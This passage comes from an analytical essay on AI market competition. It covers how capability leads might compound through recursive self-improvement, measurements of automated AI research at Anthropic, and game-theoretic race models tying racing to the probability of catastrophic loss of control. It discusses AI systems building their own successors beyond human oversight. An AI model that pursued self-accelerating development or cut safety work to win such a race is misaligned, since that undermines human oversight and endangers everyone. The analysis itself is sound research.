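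One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and maintenance, which established medical equipment makers such as General Electric were better able to provide. EMI lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight.

Suppose a model suggests a drug worth $100 million after the cost of clinical trials. If only one model could have found it and many drug companies could test it, the model's developer can demand most of the $100 million. If three models could have found it and only one drug company has the right laboratory and patients, competition between the developers pushes their payment down towards the price of the tokens. A capability lead gives a developer the stronger bargaining position, but perhaps only for three months, while clinical trials take years.

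Peterson describes a similar arrangement between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 proposed experiments and Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, which reduced the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share of the sales.

Customers may also build the AI themselves. The robotics company Figure ended its work with OpenAI because it needed models designed for its own robots. In other industries, companies have barely begun to compete for complementary assets. The 2026 paper by Demirer and colleagues, quoted by asator in *KI ist anders*, says applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy" outside a few industries.

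By Peterson's equation, if customers spend $5 trillion a year on AI software and services by 2036, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 56% of it in the demanding case and 15% in the generous one. Cloud providers, application companies and consultants will also want a share.

Developers are trying to acquire some of these assets. Anthropic bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio and has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will help customers install its models. OpenAI controls a separate company that does similar work. Such services would have to become very large to matter. The consulting firm Accenture generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, about 3% of what either developer needs in year ten of the demanding case. But installation teams and laboratories remain useful after a rival releases a better model, so buying them while ahead is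 one way to increase k.

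## Judging whether a lead could compound

The estimate of $5–11 billion for a 90-day lead assumes that rivals will keep catching up as quickly as they have since 2024. That could change, because developers now use their own models for AI research. If a better model helps its developer finish the next one sooner, the company in front could extend its lead with every generation, and the frequent changes of leader so far would be a poor guide to the future.

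The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "We are not there yet". But a lead could start to compound well before that point, because the leader's model only has to speed up research more than its rivals' models do.

### Two developers on the same path

Suppose two developers follow the same growth path three months apart, and capability means the length of task a model can complete. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's model can complete tasks 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as long as the follower's. When the follower's model can complete a 10-hour task, the leader's can complete a 17-hour one. If capability doubles every month instead, the ratio is 2^3, or 8, and the leader's model can complete an 80-hour task.

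In both cases the follower reaches the leader's current level three months later, so the leader has each new task to itself for only three months. At the faster pace, the leader has many more such tasks at any given time, so its extra profit could rise a good deal even though its lead lasts no longer.

The lag in months grows only if the leader moves faster than the follower. A leader that is 25% faster covers 15 months of the follower's progress in a year, so a three-month lead becomes six months. With monthly doubling, the leader would then be 64 times ahead.

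### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would speed up without extra staff or chips. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, so halving that computing power doubles efficiency. Their basic condition uses three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

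- a is the response of new improvements to existing efficiency.
- b is the response of new improvements to the capability of the developer's models.
- c is the response of capability to efficiency.

Progress accelerates by itself if a + bc is greater than 1. The same condition determines whether a leader pulls away from an equally equipped follower. Suppose the leader's efficiency is twice the follower's. If the sum is 0.5, the leader improves 1.4 times as much each month, but from a base twice as large, so its percentage growth is only 0.7 times the follower's and the proportional gap narrows. If the sum is 1.5, the leader improves 2.8 times as much, so its percentage growth is 1.4 times the follower's and the gap widens.

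Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to estimate how close AI is to sustaining its own progress. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15% more efficiency. Research effort and efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so 15% more effort should bring about 15% more efficiency. For progress to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

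Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they assume the older model had little effect on productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, the research group where Cunningham works, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over the same 16 points would mean a gain of only about 4% a point.

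But this conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their average gain of 9% per point. The gain per point could also have risen recently. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

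### What lengthens or shortens the lag

A leader can reinvest its extra profit, which was roughly estimated at $1.2 billion a month for a company of Anthropic's size. That is slightly more than Anthropic spent each month on research compute in the first half of 2026, so reinvesting all of it could double that spending. But Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the profit from a three-month lead mostly buys chips that arrive after the lead has ended. Anthropic also wasn't short of cash. thezvi points out that it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion.

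A company could increase its research compute more quickly by taking chips away from customers. Diverting all the capacity that served Anthropic's customers in the first half of 2026 would have raised its research compute by up to 40%, but cost it $16.3 billion in revenue.

A developer can also withhold its best model and use it only for research. Rivals then can't train on the model's outputs, and public rankings don't show the developer's full lead. Partial restrictions achieve much less. In November 2026, Anthropic released two variants of one underlying model and limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Competitors could still study the other, Fable 5.2.

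Leaks limit how long secrecy can help. If an equally equipped rival learns each new method four months after the leader finds it, the lag can't stay much above four months. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The paper is about competition between states, but companies have the same problem. Anthropic's prospectus warns that spies might take jobs there under false identities or put pressure on employees, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But if capability doubled every month, a follower four months behind would have only a sixteenth of the leader's capability.

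Limited computing power could hold back the leader's research however good its models are. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer whose models propose ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI report in which Phil Trammell argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI automates the research.

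Some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. The developer with the most chips would then have a better chance of building a growing lead than the one with the best research model.

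### Measurements of automated research

Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and those models could misjudge what counts as leading a project in the same ways Claude does.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that research moves much faster. If that work took no time at all and the other 74% took as long as before, research would move only 1.35 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the total gain. At Anthropic, for example, Claude now writes most of the code, and human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

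Cunningham and colleagues collect several other measurements:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8 times | Counts volume, not usefulness |
| Productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff | About 4 times | Relies on workers' own estimates |
| Productivity gain reported to METR by technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4–2 times | Relies on workers' own estimates |
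| How often Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions, April 2026 | 64%, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025 | Anthropic tested its own model |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding, over six months to July 2026 | Up 100 times | Started at 1% or less and measures use, not results |

Anthropic's "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5", from September 2026, comes closer to measuring progress itself and reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Progress therefore seems to have less than doubled while the amount of code rose eightfold, which fits the idea that other parts of research are now the constraint.

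Rival developers also remained close in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives March scores from the Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time.

Votes on chat answers are a weak test of research ability, though, and these votes came before Anthropic took first place on Epoch AI's index in June. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model also grew, from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026.

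### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, warns that the company's "increasing use of AI systems to accelerate our own research and development" could improve models faster than it can develop safeguards. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, adds that AI-assisted research might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

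The filing also treats automated research as a competitive necessity. In thezvi's reading, the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Reuters reporters Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found a related argument in a September draft, which describes a steady stream of overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". According to the draft, new models drive use and therefore revenue.

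These statements are good evidence of what Anthropic plans, but weaker evidence that the plan will produce a lasting lead. A prospectus has to disclose serious risks, including unlikely ones. A company selling shares also benefits if investors think that research automation will decide the winner and that the company is well placed to win.

UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic said in the amended filing of 2 November that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress. The company had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, but it was still evaluating the data.

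The same amendment gives a reason not to rely too heavily on that assessment. *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale* reports that Anthropic admits it failed to foresee significant accelerations in its past development and says it may fail again. Anthropic also doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to build frontier models without substantial human oversight, so human review could remain a bottleneck there even if full automation became technically possible.

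### Whether one developer could outgrow the rest

Much of the case for rapid acceleration comes from researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone could keep progress accelerating, even with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated about a 60% chance that such an acceleration would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

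If both developers accelerated to three times the old pace, a three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the old pace, and at ten times it would equal two and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a small difference in technical skill between developers could become a large difference in capability.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes how rivals could fall further behind. Its fictional leading company starts three to nine months ahead, and AI assistants speed up its algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026. If algorithms account for half of all progress and rivals have no such help, the company moves 25% faster overall and adds three months to its lead in a year. But even this scenario includes a large leak, in which China steals one of the company's best models.

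Critics doubt that the acceleration would last. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks stop rapid growth. Some software also has limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency, where AI research can at most double its speed. Such improvements could produce a growth spurt that ends before the leader is far ahead.

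A research lead might also bring in little extra revenue. Automated researchers may do best on problems whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities like this from the broad ones that raise economic output. A developer could improve very quickly at the narrow ones while its products for lawyers or doctors improved at the usual pace.

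Published forecasts seem to conflict partly because they cover different events. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8%. These forecasts could all be right if AI took over research without making it much faster.

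Strong feedback alone wouldn't produce a single winner. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google automated their research at about the same time, they could all accelerate while staying about three months apart. For one to outgrow the others, its methods would also have to spread slowly, and it would need enough chips to use them. This looks unlikely for now because followers have been able to copy new methods and buy the same chips, but that evidence would be weaker if a lab withheld a model for many months.

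### Observations that would distinguish the two outcomes

| Observation | If one developer is pulling away | If followers are keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| Time rivals take to match a record | Rises well above 90 days over several releases | Stays near 90 days or falls |
| Time between a model's internal use and its release | Grows to many months at the leader | Stays short or is similar at every developer |
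| Research automation at different developers | Grows much faster at the leader | Grows at a similar rate |
| Leader's share of the best research chips | Rises | Stays level or falls |

Evidence that feedback has passed the self-sustaining threshold would make the first outcome more plausible but would not prove it. Cunningham and colleagues want laboratories to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A laboratory could also give teams random amounts of staff and computing power to see which limits progress. An easier substitute would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

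Wang and Soni report that Anthropic has pledged to publish more about how it uses models to build their successors. Its figures would be of little use for judging relative speed unless another leading developer published the same measures.

For now, outsiders can track only the first observation in the table with any confidence, and any warning from it would be slow. A leader working 25% faster than its rivals would add about three months to its lead in a year. Rivals have taken between 22 and 216 days to match past records on Epoch AI's index, so several releases might pass before anyone could distinguish a compounding lead from ordinary variation.

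## Working out how the prize for being first affects safety

The prize for being first gives a developer a reason to cut any safety work that delays a release, but a capability lead gives the developer time to do that work and still finish first.

Suppose being first earns an extra $1.2 billion a month, the rough estimate for a company of Anthropic's size. If the company is three months ahead, a month of extra testing costs it $1.2 billion, because it still leads for the other two months. If it is only two weeks ahead, the same testing lets a rival take first place. In a market that tips to one winner, the company could then lose nearly everything.

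### Safety as the lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) combines both effects in one formula. The model became the starting point for much later work after its journal publication in 2016. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI. With probability s, that AI works as intended and the winner receives 1. Otherwise, it causes a disaster and everyone receives 0.

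A team gets 1 – e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes a rival's victory. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

For companies, enmity can represent the share of the leader's profit that a company loses by not being first, instead of hostility. In the earlier Cournot example, the leader earned $7.6 million and each rival earned $3.1 million, about 40% as much, so enmity was about 0.6. In the Bertrand example, the rivals earned nothing, so enmity was 1.

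Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The leader's safety then follows in four steps:

1. To win, the second team must cut its safety below s – Δ, where s is the leader's safety.
2. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s – Δ, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
3. Losing is worth (1 – e)s.
4. The second team accepts defeat if (1 – e)s is at least s – Δ, which means that s is no more than Δ/e.

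The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the second team to undercut it. That level is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2, safety is 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and 0.2 at an enmity of 1, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80% even though nobody's technology has changed. With a lead of 0.5, safety is complete at an enmity of 0.5 but falls to 0.5 at an enmity of 1. If the two best teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions, however small the prize.

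A winner-take-all market is therefore most dangerous when the race is close. The formula makes the strong assumptions that each team chooses its level of safety only once and that every unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit. In practice, some safety work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, can also improve the product.

### More teams and more information

When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it narrows the gap between the best two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, that gap averages μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so average safety is μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is no larger than e. A higher μ means skill matters more relative to the speed a team gains by skipping precautions.

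Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. With μ at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
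| Five teams, enmity 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

The race is safest when teams don't know how close they are to each other. A small cut in safety changes the result only if the race is close, so a team without that knowledge can't tell whether a cut would help it win. A team that knows its rival is just ahead knows that a small cut will be enough to win.

Adding teams can make the race safer. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

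Racing also leaves the firms themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives each firm's expected payoff in the model. With two firms, enmity at 1, μ at 0.5 and public capabilities, that payoff is 0.08, compared with 0.5 if both firms were completely safe. Firms would gain from an agreement that reduced the danger, and sharing the prize would help by lowering their effective enmity.

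### A contest that depends on arrival dates

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Gan's working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) lets the advantage of arriving early vary. In Gan's model, each laboratory always uses 5% of its computing power for safety and decides how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

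The race is over a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If laboratory n reaches the end in month Tₙ, its chance of winning a commercial prize is:

pₙ = e^(–κTₙ) / (e^(–κT₁) + … + e^(–κT_N))

N is the number of laboratories and κ is contest sensitivity. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. When κ is 0, arrival dates don't affect who wins, and the prize is awarded by lottery. When κ is very large, the first to arrive almost certainly wins, as in a winner-take-all market.

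All the laboratories share the risk of catastrophe. Gan adds up the danger over the takeoff period as a cumulative hazard, H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 – e^(–H). Moving more slowly gives safety research more time, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. In the main scenario the first effect is larger, because an extra year of safety research cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it would have been.

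Equally matched laboratories race until:

V = Nr + κ(N – 1)π

V is the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay would lower cumulative hazard. The monthly discount rate is r, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories would earn if they avoided catastrophe.

To derive the condition, consider one laboratory that speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier:

1. It adds V/N to the industry's cumulative hazard, because each laboratory's models account for one Nth of the total danger.
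2. It gains r by receiving its money sooner.
3. It gains κ(N – 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize.
4. It stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the two gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition.

A rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory stops where V = r. If all the laboratories speed up together, they bear all the extra danger and none gains on the others.

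### Results for three laboratories

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The discounting and shared-danger term, Nr, is then 0.75%, and the contest term is 7.5%. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.083. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, which is 33 times smaller.

The table combines Gan's results with the chances that his contest formula gives to a laboratory ahead of two equally matched rivals.

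| Contest sensitivity | Chance of winning, three months ahead | Chance of winning, a year ahead | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lottery) | 33% | 33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 0.0375 (half) | 36% | 44% | 29 months | 49% |
| 0.075 (main case) | 39% | 55% | 18 months | 75% |
| 0.15 (double) | 44% | 75% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | – | – | 69 months | 6% |

The main case is far from winner-take-all. A three-month lead, typical on Epoch AI's index since 2024, raises a laboratory's chance of winning only from 33% to 39%. The winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. The laboratories still race fast, because each takes into account only a third of the danger it adds.

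Under the common rule, laboratories would use 0.06% of their computing power for capability research. This would restrict research less than the figure suggests, because computing power doubles every six months in the model. By month 69, 0.06% of the total is more than three times what a racing laboratory uses for research at the start. If the rule could delay the end by at most a year, the best possible result would be a 30-month takeoff with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

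### How much these numbers prove

These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates of real risk. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, then chose the contest sensitivity that would make them do so.

The model therefore can't show that competition makes real laboratories fast. Discounting and shared danger explain 0.75 points of the 8.3 needed, and the calibration attributes the rest to the contest. Laboratories might also race because they underestimate the danger or trust themselves more than their rivals. The payoff also leaves out current sales, which a real laboratory needs to pay for its chips.

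The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which change is calculated first. Moving from the race to a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points, from 75% to 6%. If the contest is removed first, the probability falls to 12%, so that step accounts for 91% of the reduction. If each laboratory first takes full account of the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction.

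Both answers are correct, because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed. The average over the two orders is 65%, but it falls to 44% when Gan lowers the assumed catastrophe probability from 75% to 25%. The race then adds 21 points of risk instead of 69.

If the probability is below about 12%, no value of contest sensitivity produces an equilibrium in which half of all computing power goes to research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5–10%. Those surveys don't assume a rapid takeoff, and estimates that did should be higher, but many researchers may still hold views under which this calibration fails. It also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months.

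Another important limit is that safety effort is fixed. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the racing risk from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories respond by putting three-quarters of their computing power into capability research, leaving nothing for customers. With the same safety share, a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4%. Gan therefore thinks safety audits, such as those in the White House accord, could lower the risk but wouldn't slow the race.

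### The number of laboratories and open publication

With two laboratories instead of three, the takeoff lasts 28 months and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four or five, the takeoff lasts 15 months and the probability is 81%. An added laboratory gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from, and each laboratory then takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

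This result assumes that total danger stays the same when a laboratory joins, as long as everyone's research share is unchanged. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, the laboratories may slow down when a fourth rival joins, because each one's chance of winning has fallen. Total risk still rises with every added laboratory in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one to five laboratories.

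If only one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, but this reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Open publication has a much larger effect in the model. If every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, so working faster no longer improves any laboratory's odds of winning. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others, so each takes the full danger into account. The laboratories then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

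Real publication would fall well short of this. Gan notes that a delay before publishing restores part of the head start, that laboratories could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. The model also defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it leaves out deliberate misuse of published methods. And it holds the prize fixed, although competition between identical AI systems could push prices down to cost and leave little to win.

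### Why firms might race towards a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual work, while safety lowers the chance of what the economists call doom.

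Dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Gan gets a similar result even though each laboratory added to his model brings its own computing power. The two results are only partly independent, because both depend on the assumption that being early brings a valuable prize.

Above a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that builds it, but firms still race. Suppose AGI would earn the winner $100 billion, doom would cost every firm $200 billion, and the chance of doom is 40%. The expected value of winning is 60% of $100 billion minus 40% of $200 billion, or −$20 billion. A firm that drops out while another finishes faces the same chance of doom with no prize, for an expected value of −$80 billion. In an interview published by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda said that firms continue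 "because other firms are racing".

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra computing power makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but can make it safer when there are few, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. A limit on chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only two or three developers.

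They are also more optimistic than Gan about one firm's restraint. If a firm can credibly commit to being slower and safer, its rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals follow a small slowdown only if the prize is large enough relative to what every laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. His main case is exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't react to a small change.

### When rivals can see and respond

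None of these models lets a firm change its speed after seeing what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is lower than the firms' top speed of 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

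Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at a smaller rate β. The effective hazard, λ, summarises the danger of racing from the threshold as one constant rate. The possible outcomes depend on two cut-offs:

| Effective hazard | Example with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than (1 – g)(α – β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and lasting restraint is impossible |
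| Between the cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Both race, or both keep to the safety threshold |
| More than (1 – g)α | Above 1 | Restraint can last, and an unconditional race can't |

In the middle range, the firms prefer restraint, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. But if the rival will stop once it catches up, the leader earns more by slowing down.

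Here too, a lead gives room for safety, but the leader has to give up that lead. It waits at the threshold until the follower catches up, and then both advance together. If safety is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Rivalry has a different effect here than in Gan's model. When the hazard above the threshold is constant, a higher β makes restraint possible over a wider range of risks, because a race that both firms join becomes less profitable. The upper cut-off doesn't change. Racing becomes more attractive when α, the gain from a firm's own progress, is higher. Gan's laboratories choose their speed once, so they can't threaten to respond to a rival that speeds up.

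Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information also reverses when teams can respond to each other. If teams choose only once, they can use knowledge of their rivals' capabilities to work out how little safety they need to cut to win, but if they can respond, each team can use the same knowledge to check that the other is holding back.

Secrecy weakens that check. Suppose a firm that develops safely moves at half of top speed, and a firm can hide its progress for six months. If one firm races at top speed while its rival keeps to the safe pace, it will have a lead worth three months of full-speed work by the time the rival notices. At low risk, restraint fails even if rivals see new capabilities after a very short delay. In the middle range of risk, if the hazard can't rise too far, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. At high risk, it can last however long the delay is.

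Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is less reassuring about transparency. In its model, a firm that stops can never restart. If risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. When firms notice each other's decisions too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Somewhat faster detection can make matters worse when a firm also suspects that its rival may never stop. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so each waits for the other to go first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is even faster.

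High risk leads to restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but to a race to disaster in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. In the first, two firms can protect their own profits by stopping, provided that each notices and trusts the other. In the second, a firm that stops is still exposed to the danger its rivals create. A market with two developers and good monitoring should be more like the first model, and a market with many developers more like the second.

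### Imitation and an experiment on falling behind

The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues developed an evolutionary model of a race, in which teams tend to copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), by Cimpeanu, Han and colleagues, describes the basic version. Teams need a set number of steps to win, and in each round they either follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down, or ignore them.

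A team using strategy B switches to strategy A with probability 1/(1 + e^(–β(f_A – f_B))), where f_A and f_B are the strategies' average payoffs. Here β has a different meaning: it is how strongly payoffs influence imitation. When β is 0, the probability of switching is 1/2, and when β is high, nearly all teams copy the strategy that earns more. According to Bova and colleagues, firms in these models often ignore safety norms unless policy gives them a reason not to.

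Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game. They recruited participants online and analysed data from 338 of them, from 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone furthest won 100 points.

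Each Unsafe choice raised a player's chance of a setback, which wiped out all the points of a player who won or tied. A player who chose Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

The results supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

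The rules of the game may explain the first result. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win. It adds a setback risk of about 7% in the 60% group and 10% in the 90% group. The expected payoff is about 103 points in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group, compared with 59 for always playing safe and sharing the prize. Both groups therefore had a strong reason to choose Unsafe at least once.

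The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions and found most clearly that people responded to their opponents. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8–1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 34% in one full analysis, with a p-value of 0.048. In the other, which left out each player's first choice, the increase was 27% and the p-value was 0.113, so chance could easily explain it. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates are reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

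Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't prove that one choice caused the next. A player often falls behind because the opponent has been choosing Unsafe, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, helped fund the work.

The experiment also doesn't test the effect of a larger prize, since every pair competed for the same 100 points. A better test would vary the prize and the starting lead separately. It would also make some of the harm fall on the other player, because each participant in this game risked only their own points.

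### When customers and courts reward safety

Competition can favour the safer developer if customers notice the difference. One can add this to Armstrong and colleagues' model by supposing that customers offset a fraction k of the score a team loses by being safe. A team's score becomes c – (1 – k)s, and the leader's safety becomes Δ/(e(1 – k)), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead Δ of 0.2 and an enmity e of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 if customers don't care about safety, 0.4 if they offset half the loss, and 1 if they offset 80% of it.

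*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* describes a game in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but customers may find out that a team has ignored precautions and refuse its products. Suppose two teams share sales of $10 million a round, precautions cost $1 million, and ignoring them makes a team 1.5 times as fast. A careful team with a careful rival makes $4 million. A careless team with the same rival makes $6 million if customers don't find out and nothing if they do, so ignoring precautions is more profitable on average only if the chance of being found out is below a third.

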